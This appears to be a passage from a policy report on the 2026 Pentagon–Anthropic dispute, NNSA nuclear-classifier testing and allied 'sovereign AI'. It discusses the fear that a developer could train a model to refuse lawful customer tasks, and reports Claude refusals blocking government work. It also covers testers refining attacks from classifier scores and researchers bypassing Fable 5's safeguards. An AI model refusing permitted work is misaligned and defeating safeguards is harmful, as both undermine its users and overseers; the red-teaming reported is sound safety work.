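Also on 4 March, the news site The Information published what it said was a memo Amodei had sent to his staff on the evening of the posts. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about them "straight up lies". He wrote that the department disfavored Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The emails in the court record end on 4 March, but the record doesn't show whether the leak ended the talks.

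Anthropic filed lawsuits in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Other parts of the government soon wanted to work with the company again. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, and on 17 April Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" at the White House.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon starts from the same argument it makes for the any-lawful-use clause, that elected officials, not a company's staff, should answer for a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* that if a company's models are part of sensitive military systems, the military needs full access to them. Joel Thayer, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, while 15 supported Anthropic. In *AFPI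 Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier staying inside critical systems while reserving control over lawful uses.

The second part of the argument is that an AI developer, unlike a truck maker, can train values into its product. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, which include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". If Anthropic found a lawful use intolerable, it could train the next version to avoid that use. Nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights, so the Pentagon might not notice the change until Claude declined a request during a battle. The government told the court it feared that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously"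 change a model to suit its own moral judgments.

This is the Pentagon's best argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic acting in bad faith. But it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The remaining issue was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. The department has some reason to trust a supplier less when it has said which lawful uses it can't accept. Yet a company planning to sabotage its customer would hardly have announced its objections in advance or offered to help the customer leave.

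Michael's memorandum also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said under oath that this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, and that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two bans. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, saw this as an offer to relax a ban. She found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

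Michael's complaint still has some merit. Allowing exceptions by telephone gives the military more freedom than a flat ban, but it could leave a commander waiting while an executive decides whether an operation may continue. If his account of the meeting is right, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public assurance that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

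The memorandum also charged that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that the contract clearly allowed, referring to the executive's remark to a software vendor. By the time of the memorandum, Amodei had told the department that he did not object to that use.

### Two laws with different wording

Both laws let officials keep a risky supplier out of government systems, but Congress wrote them eight years apart and defined the risk differently.

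| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of any agency it covers |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
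| Warning to the supplier | Not required; the secretary must explain the decision to Congress | Required in advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to sue twice because the 2018 law sends every challenge directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit).

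The Pentagon's case depended on the word "adversary" in the 2010 law. Anthropic was a vetted American supplier that stated its terms openly, so the Pentagon had to show that a stubborn negotiator could count as an adversary. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The 2018 law applies to "any person," including an American company with a security clearance, so the Pentagon did not need to identify an enemy. The law's term "manipulate" can describe hostile tampering or ordinary handling, and the case in Washington therefore depended largely on whether the word implies a bad motive.

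### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause. On 27 August, she decided the case without a trial and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, although one of those rulings applied to only some of the agencies.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for what they say. For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government didn't dispute the deterrent effect. On whether the speech was a substantial reason, Lin relied largely on officials' own words. Michael's memorandum gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press"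 as one reason the risk had become unacceptable.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, but Lin thought it had not proved this. The two bans had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until after the dispute reached the newspapers. The government also weakened its case by saying that it feared secret tampering whatever the contract said, because that meant Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

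The timing is less conclusive than Lin suggests. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract clause. Press coverage and Amodei's essay had already appeared, so he could have been responding to either the refusal or the publicity. The scale of the punishment is better evidence, because a refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using it.

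Courts give the government more freedom to act on the speech of its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this rule didn't apply, because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private firms go far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that the government would have lost even under that rule. At the hearing, a judge had asked the government's lawyer hypothetically whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

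The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away someone's rights. Anthropic had lost its reputation as a safe supplier and its right to compete for federal work, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and Lin thought that Anthropic, if warned, could have shown this was technically impossible. She also saw no urgency, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

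**Unlawful agency action.** The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down agency decisions that exceed the agency's powers or lack a reasoned basis. The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commerce with Anthropic, and asked Lin to assume he hadn't meant what he wrote. She declined, noting that he had never withdrawn it.

She found several faults in the formal designation. Anthropic did not fit the definition, because the 2010 law concerns covert acts, not open positions in a negotiation. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees that discussed none. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

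Lin also concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 17 March he swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk in future updates.

Federal law forbids agencies to impose unauthorized penalties. Anthropic won its claim under this rule against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. It lost against five, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record didn't show that their actions were final.

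Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no authority at all to issue his order. Lin held that citing a few procurement laws in passing was not enough to support it.

### The appeals court's ruling

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit had first refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but regarded it as a limited financial risk to one company. They gave more weight to the danger of a court managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", while the United States was at war with Iran. When the same three judges heard arguments on 19 May, two of them, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US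 Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority when the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so it controls how the product works and can deny its customer a function. Katsas called this a "certainty" and said the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He read the law as applying to what a supplier does, whatever its motives.

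Anthropic had argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" implied bad intent throughout the definition. The majority replied that "manipulate" appears twice in it and doesn't always imply bad intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The text gives the majority some support, because "extract data", another item on the list, can also describe innocent conduct. But the majority's reading is broad, since every software company arranges and controls what its product does, and most products have functions that the maker has switched off. The law keeps an agency from designating them all by requiring it to find that the step is necessary and that no milder one is reasonably available, so the law's limits depend on how closely judges check those findings.

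The two courts also described the facts differently. Lin treated Anthropic's limits on defense work as purely contractual. The majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic can't enforce a ban on a copy already on a Secret network but could train the next copy to decline what the ban covers.

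There is little evidence that it would do so. The majority pointed out that Anthropic had trained Claude not to help make biological or chemical weapons, and that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users. The refusals Lin discussed came from the CDC's commercial Claude, not Claude Gov.

The majority also said that a "dispute arose" over whether the two bans covered an overseas operation, and that this left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. According to Lin, one executive asked a question and took no further action.

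**Retaliation.** The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it favored more regulation of AI. The wording of the two laws can't explain this disagreement with Lin, because the same First Amendment applied in both courts. The judges disagreed partly because they reviewed different acts. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which the refusal explains fairly well. Lin weighed the designation together with Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott, which the refusal does not explain.

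The 2018 law requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, both can come after the designation, but must be provided as soon as practicable. Hegseth declared an urgent interest, and the majority held that he notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair opportunity to object. The majority also said that any shortfall was harmless because hearing from the company earlier would not have changed his decision.

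Lin had rejected a similar argument. The government told her there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action", and she answered that he might have changed his mind if he had known how Claude worked. She quoted a decision that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued in August for Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court had declined to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with that decision, and it rewards an official for making up his mind early. The urgency was also doubtful. In its first request to suspend the designation, Anthropic pointed out that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

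Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She thought the majority had read the 2018 law too broadly. Congress passed it, she wrote, to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor that disagrees with the defense secretary must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

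Her reading has support outside the court. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements about the law describe a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

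### What remains in force

Lin's ruling struck down most of what the two posts had ordered. Trump's ban no longer binds the civilian agencies in the case, though the ruling doesn't require any agency to buy Claude. Hegseth can't make contractors give up unrelated business with Anthropic, and the designation under the 2010 law is void. Lin made the protection permanent, and by mid-October nothing further had happened in the case, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

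The designation under the 2018 law survives, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once". That designation alone allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department gave an assurance in the California case that a contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for a Pentagon system. This had reassured some contractors, but it concerned only the 2010 law. The Pentagon's removal order bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in any work for the department, so a programmer who relied on the assurance could now put an employer in breach.

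On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, Foretek reported. That is hard to reconcile with the ruling, which redefines supply chain risk for every agency the law covers.

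Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the court let such rulings stand. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote on 20 November.

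## Work with national laboratories and nuclear agencies

Neither Anthropic nor the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could have checked on its own whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency had been helping the company with this testing for almost two years when it sent Anthropic stop-work orders in March 2026.

American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data, which only people with the right clearance may see. A developer's staff can ask a model about warheads but can't tell whether its answers are right. An NNSA physicist can, but may not confirm a correct answer to an uncleared engineer because that would reveal classified information. NNSA has no frontier model of its own and can't see what the public asks Claude.

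### The nuclear classifier

NNSA staff began in April 2024 by red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately attacking it to find out how it fails. They worked in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of this, the two sides started to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic describes the process in these steps:

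1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate work toward a weapon from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
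5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts let NNSA check the classifier without releasing classified material and without Anthropic handing over its users' conversations. The final set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. That is too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of the 80.

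False alarms matter more in real use because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a chatbot is harmless. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts and flag 999 harmless conversations, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

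Anthropic read the test as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions, but it did flag some once it was running on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second program that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gives more context than a single conversation. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running. That is mildly encouraging, but the testers wrote their prompts to be concerning, and a person with a real plan would try to hide it.

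Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She previously worked in nuclear safety, and the institute is a research group critical of the AI industry. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal any and the classifier protects nothing.

Her argument is strong against any claim that the classifier keeps secrets safe. It is weaker against the more modest claim that the classifier can find people who seem to want a weapon, since it can do that whether or not Claude knows anything useful. NNSA's red team was in a position to find out how much Claude knows, but Anthropic's account of the project doesn't say what they found, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier addresses a serious danger or a remote one.

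Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so they could build similar filters with NNSA. Otherwise, a determined person could switch to a chatbot without one.

### Models for research at the laboratories

The Energy Department also wants its own scientists to use the models. Most of its laboratories mainly do open science, which researchers publish. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia do open science too, but they also design and maintain nuclear warheads for NNSA.

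In February 2025, over a thousand scientists at several laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on problems from their own fields. In that time they could judge whether the models were worth using, but not whether the models improved their research.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from all three weapons laboratories would share it. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said the models would help with threats to the nation as well as with scientific work.

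The Venado supercomputer opened in 2024 for unclassified research on subjects such as materials, disease and the power grid. Early in 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network, and its users turned to national security topics, including plutonium aging and guardrails against biological threats, according to ExecutiveGov. Plutonium aging matters because the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992 and has to judge by other means whether old warheads still work.

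Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August 2025 its Venado supercomputer, then the 19th-fastest in the world, was running OpenAI's o3 model on its NVIDIA chips. NNSA (2025) also announced this, and its acting head called AI the defining technology of the century. Neither announcement included a result that the model had helped produce.

Six months after o3 was deployed on Venado, OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until its Pentagon agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the deployment, which put o3 on a government machine on a classified network, serving the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. OpenAI may have meant only work for the Pentagon. Nobody has explained publicly what filters, if any, run beside o3 on Venado.

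Lawrence Livermore, Anthropic's main research customer among the weapons laboratories, expanded its use of Claude for Enterprise, the version Anthropic sells to large organizations. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* lists nuclear deterrence among the research areas. Much of the physics and computing behind deterrence is unclassified, so this work isn't necessarily secret.

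### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific discovery with AI, by executive order on 24 November 2025. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic's announcement shows how tentative these agreements were at first. Anthropic suggested that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research, propose experiments and find patterns in old data that people had missed, but it wrote of "potential future arrangements" and what it "aspires" to do. The finished projects it cited, such as the nuclear classifier, predated the mission.

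Most of the work the companies have described is open science, but the Genesis Mission also has a weapons side. NNSA has built a cloud with Amazon Web Services for Secret Restricted Data, the first it has authorized for such data across all its sites. Warhead designers and the plants that make the parts can use the same engineering and simulation tools there. NNSA says the cloud will also support its part of the Genesis Mission. A company that joins the mission to help with fusion or new materials is therefore in a program that also serves the weapons complex, even if its model is never used on a warhead design.

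### What the ban on Anthropic interrupted

The ban affected both the safety work and the research. NNSA told its teams to "pause work" on any NNSA-funded project that used Anthropic's AI, which covered far more than Anthropic's own contracts. A spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all uses of its technology.

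The public record doesn't show which projects the stop-work orders covered. The orders would not have switched off the nuclear classifier, which runs on Anthropic's systems. But they could have stopped NNSA from testing new models or updating its list of warning signs in the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, its strongest model so far.

The pause soon lost its legal basis when the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, barred the agencies from "issuing or maintaining" any instruction that carried out Trump's order. The Energy Department posted the injunction on its website. GSA restored Anthropic's technology the next day, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The health department told its staff they could use Claude again, according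 to TechRadar's *Federal workers can access Claude AI again*.

NNSA's work with Anthropic probably resumed as well, but there is no clear public confirmation. An office that had switched to another supplier in March did not have to switch back. In August the government's lawyers were still arguing that the Energy Department and others had only done "internal IT housekeeping" when they cut Anthropic off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument and held the department's action unlawful. The appeals court's September decision in favor of the Pentagon did not change that ruling.

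### Government testing for cyber and other risks

Developers work on most other security risks with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers to test models before release for how they might contribute to cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

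Anthropic has given the American testers and their British counterparts unusually close access. As they typed, they could see the scores that its safety classifiers assigned to their prompts, so they could tell which attacks were close to working and improve them. An ordinary attacker sees only whether the model answers. At critical stages, the testers and the company spoke every day.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not require a public account of the results. They also left out some frontier developers.

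On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. He had planned to sign a broader version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The signed order does not require a license or permit for new models (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026). Developers can volunteer their most advanced models for a government review of up to 30 days before release.

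The National Security Agency (NSA) has a central part in deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Trump gave it and other agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations and to set the score above which a model qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He also told the NSA, the Pentagon and civilian agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws, Lawfare reports.

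The case for involving the NSA resembles the case for involving NNSA in testing models for nuclear risks. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows which attacks work, and much of that knowledge is secret. But the NSA, unlike NNSA, could use the capability it would be testing for. Early access to a model that finds unknown flaws in foreign software could help it spy as well as test. The clearinghouse is meant to get flaws repaired, so the NSA would have to decide which aim comes first.

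Within ten days, the government showed that it could issue orders as well as requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic took both down for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to discover software flaws. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was widely available again. It restored Mythos 5 only to American organizations that the government had approved, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). At the administration's request, OpenAI temporarily limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers.

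Officials had a specific flaw to worry about, and a short delay does less harm than a wave of break-ins. But neither company faced the review Trump had described, because the agencies had not finished designing it. A developer that declines a voluntary review now knows that the Commerce Department can take its model off the market anyway.

Because the benchmark is classified, the public may never learn where the agencies set the threshold, and it isn't clear whether they met the August deadline. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Mythos 5 was one of the models the agency most needed to understand.

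## Developers outside the United States and China

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which cut off allied governments. Allies can avoid a repeat by backing a developer at home, and France has gone furthest in doing so. French forces have a supplier that wants no say in how they use its models, an arrangement the Pentagon had to fight for. But those models are weaker than the best American ones.

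### What buyers mean by "sovereign AI"

Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) describes "sovereign AI" as an attempt by countries such as South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. These countries want local models, local data centers and control over their data. A ministry choosing a supplier therefore needs to ask whether it will hold its own copy of the model's weights, who will run the computers, and which government's law could stop the service.

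| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the computers | Whose law can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's public service | Anthropic | Anthropic and its cloud providers | American |
| An American model on an ally's isolated cloud | The host has a copy | The ally or a contractor | American law can hold back new versions |
| Mistral's models in French data centers | The customer or its host has a copy | The ministry or a French host | French and European |
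| An open-weight model that a ministry downloads | The ministry | The ministry | Its own, though the developer can withhold later versions |

A domestic supplier matters mainly for legal reasons and for access to future versions. A copy of an American model on an isolated server would keep working if the supply were cut off, but it would soon be out of date.

In ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse*, Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital industry association Bitkom, says a sovereign country has strong abilities in key technologies and can choose freely where to buy the rest. By that standard, a country could buy American models and still be sovereign, as long as it had alternatives.

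### France and Mistral

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and two former Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company publishes the weights of many of its models. In February 2025 it agreed to develop vision-language-action models with Helsing, a German maker of drones and military software whose strike drones were already in Ukraine, according to Helsing (2025). These models turn images and written or spoken instructions into commands for a machine. More than a year later, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) still described the partnership's aims and named no finished product.

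The French armed forces ministry signed a memorandum with Mistral in March 2025 and a framework agreement on 16 December. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that the agreement covers all the armed forces and several public bodies under the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. The agreement runs for three years, and the ministry has not disclosed the price. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, citing the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle, lists possible uses including transcribing speech, translating, analyzing documents and improving the ministry's own models.

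Mistral says its models will run on French infrastructure and that it will adapt them with military data. More than a year before the agreement, Ministère des Armées (2024) announced what it called Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI. The ministry's staff also built a chatbot, GenIAl, on open-weight models in 2024, and it had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. Neither Mistral nor the ministry has said whether Mistral's closed models will be added to GenIAl.

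Mistral's published limits hardly apply to this arrangement. Its *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", wording similar to what OpenAI deleted in 2024. But the policy covers only Mistral's own platform and exempts open models and models on a customer's or partner's servers. An officer can therefore ask a model on a ministry server to help plan an attack without breaking the policy, although the same request to Mistral's public chatbot would break it.

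Mistral AI (2026) publishes separate terms for customers who host its models themselves, and these contain no general ban on military use. They let Mistral audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, and charge for unauthorized use or order the destruction of unauthorized copies. These clauses protect Mistral's revenue and its weights. The ministry's contract isn't public and could contain use limits, but Mensch's statements make that unlikely.

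"Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mistral told AFP in May (*Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used*, 2026). The company argued that a defense ministry has far more legitimacy to make those choices than a technology supplier, but accepted that it is responsible for choosing its customers. The Pentagon made the same argument about legitimacy to Anthropic. The argument is strongest when the customer is a democracy with strict surveillance law. It applies less well to customers abroad, where the choice of customer is the only limit Mistral claims to apply.

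Mistral already has foreign military customers. In June 2025, Luxembourg's army agreed to two contracts worth €44 million over five years. Singapore's defense technology agency is working with Mistral on AI agents and on models that could help drones navigate by themselves, according to FCC Singapore, the French chamber of commerce there. Defense brings in 10–15% of Mistral's revenue, a far larger share than the 2025 Pentagon agreements could have brought Google or OpenAI, so Mistral has a stronger financial reason to please its military customers.

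France is also putting AI into weapons through Airbus, which could play the role that Palantir plays in the United States. In December 2025, Airbus won a contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to French weapons, communication and cybersecurity systems (Airbus, 2025). Five months later, it signed a five-year partnership with Mistral that includes military aerospace, though neither company has said that Mistral's models will be used under the earlier contract. France also tried to share the cost with its neighbors through Arcadia, a command-and-control program with Mistral, Thales and Safran. Arcadia failed to win European funding in October 2026 because it seemed "too typically French", according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

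### Germany and Canada

Helsing, Germany's leading military AI company, has proposed an autonomous fighter jet. It is not a frontier AI developer, which may be why it turned to Mistral for language models. In July 2026 Helsing raised $1.8 billion at an $18 billion valuation, according to Defense News' *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe's biggest defense-startup round* (2026).

Aleph Alpha was supposed to be Germany's answer to OpenAI. Its revenue was less than €1 million in 2023, and it later stopped developing frontier models and turned to helping companies and public agencies use AI. On 16 September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with Cohere of Toronto, whose models run inside a customer's own systems. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million and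 will supply computing power from its own cloud.

The company that Cohere and Aleph Alpha are forming will be called Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) promised safeguards that meet the sovereignty requirements of both Canada and Germany, but regulators had not yet approved the deal when the companies signed it. The companies describe governments as a core market, but much less is public about their military work than about Mistral's. Germany will keep a research center and a say in the company, but it will no longer have a mainly German model developer.

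### Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea

Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but Britain has no control over who buys DeepMind's models. Google bought the laboratory in 2014, seven years before Parliament gave ministers broad powers to block foreign takeovers on security grounds. DeepMind staff in London who protest against military contracts are trying to change a decision that Google makes in California.

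The British government has mostly bought American technology and asked for investment in return. It signed general agreements on AI in public services with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. In September, the Ministry of Defence chose Google Cloud for an isolated cloud worth about £400 million. The same month, Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and agreed with the government to look for up to £750 million of military work over five years. British data stay in Britain under the Google deal, but both suppliers remain subject to American law.

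Israel also relies on American cloud providers, but a provider can withdraw, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported in March 2025 that the unit was training its own language model, which would not be subject to a provider's terms, on intercepted Palestinian conversations.

South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, including groups led by LG and SK Telecom, to compete at building national models. Japan is also pursuing its own models. Yet OpenAI listed both countries as cyber defense partners in July 2026, along with Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast. For these governments, sovereign AI supplements American models rather than replacing them.

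The owners of the "sovereign" companies are more international than their marketing suggests.

| Company | Known owners | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Founders; ASML of the Netherlands, which bought 11% in 2025; Samsung; Luxembourg; Nvidia and other American investors | Over €21 billion, September 2026 |
| Helsing | Mostly European, by its own account; also American funds and Canada's public pension fund | $18 billion, July 2026 |
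| Cohere with Aleph Alpha | About 90% for Cohere's shareholders and 10% for Aleph Alpha's, as planned in April 2026 | About $20 billion, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Not separate |

The information on Mistral's investors comes from dpa-AFX's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein* (2026), and the split at Cohere comes from a report by the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Infinity Compliance reposted. ASML's share of Mistral may have changed in the company's September funding round, which Samsung led.

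### What the American cut-off changed

The June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's customers share one cloud service, so the company could not easily separate them by nationality, and it shut both models down worldwide. The European Commission had only recently gained access. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the order stopped allies from using the models for cyber defense just when they needed them.

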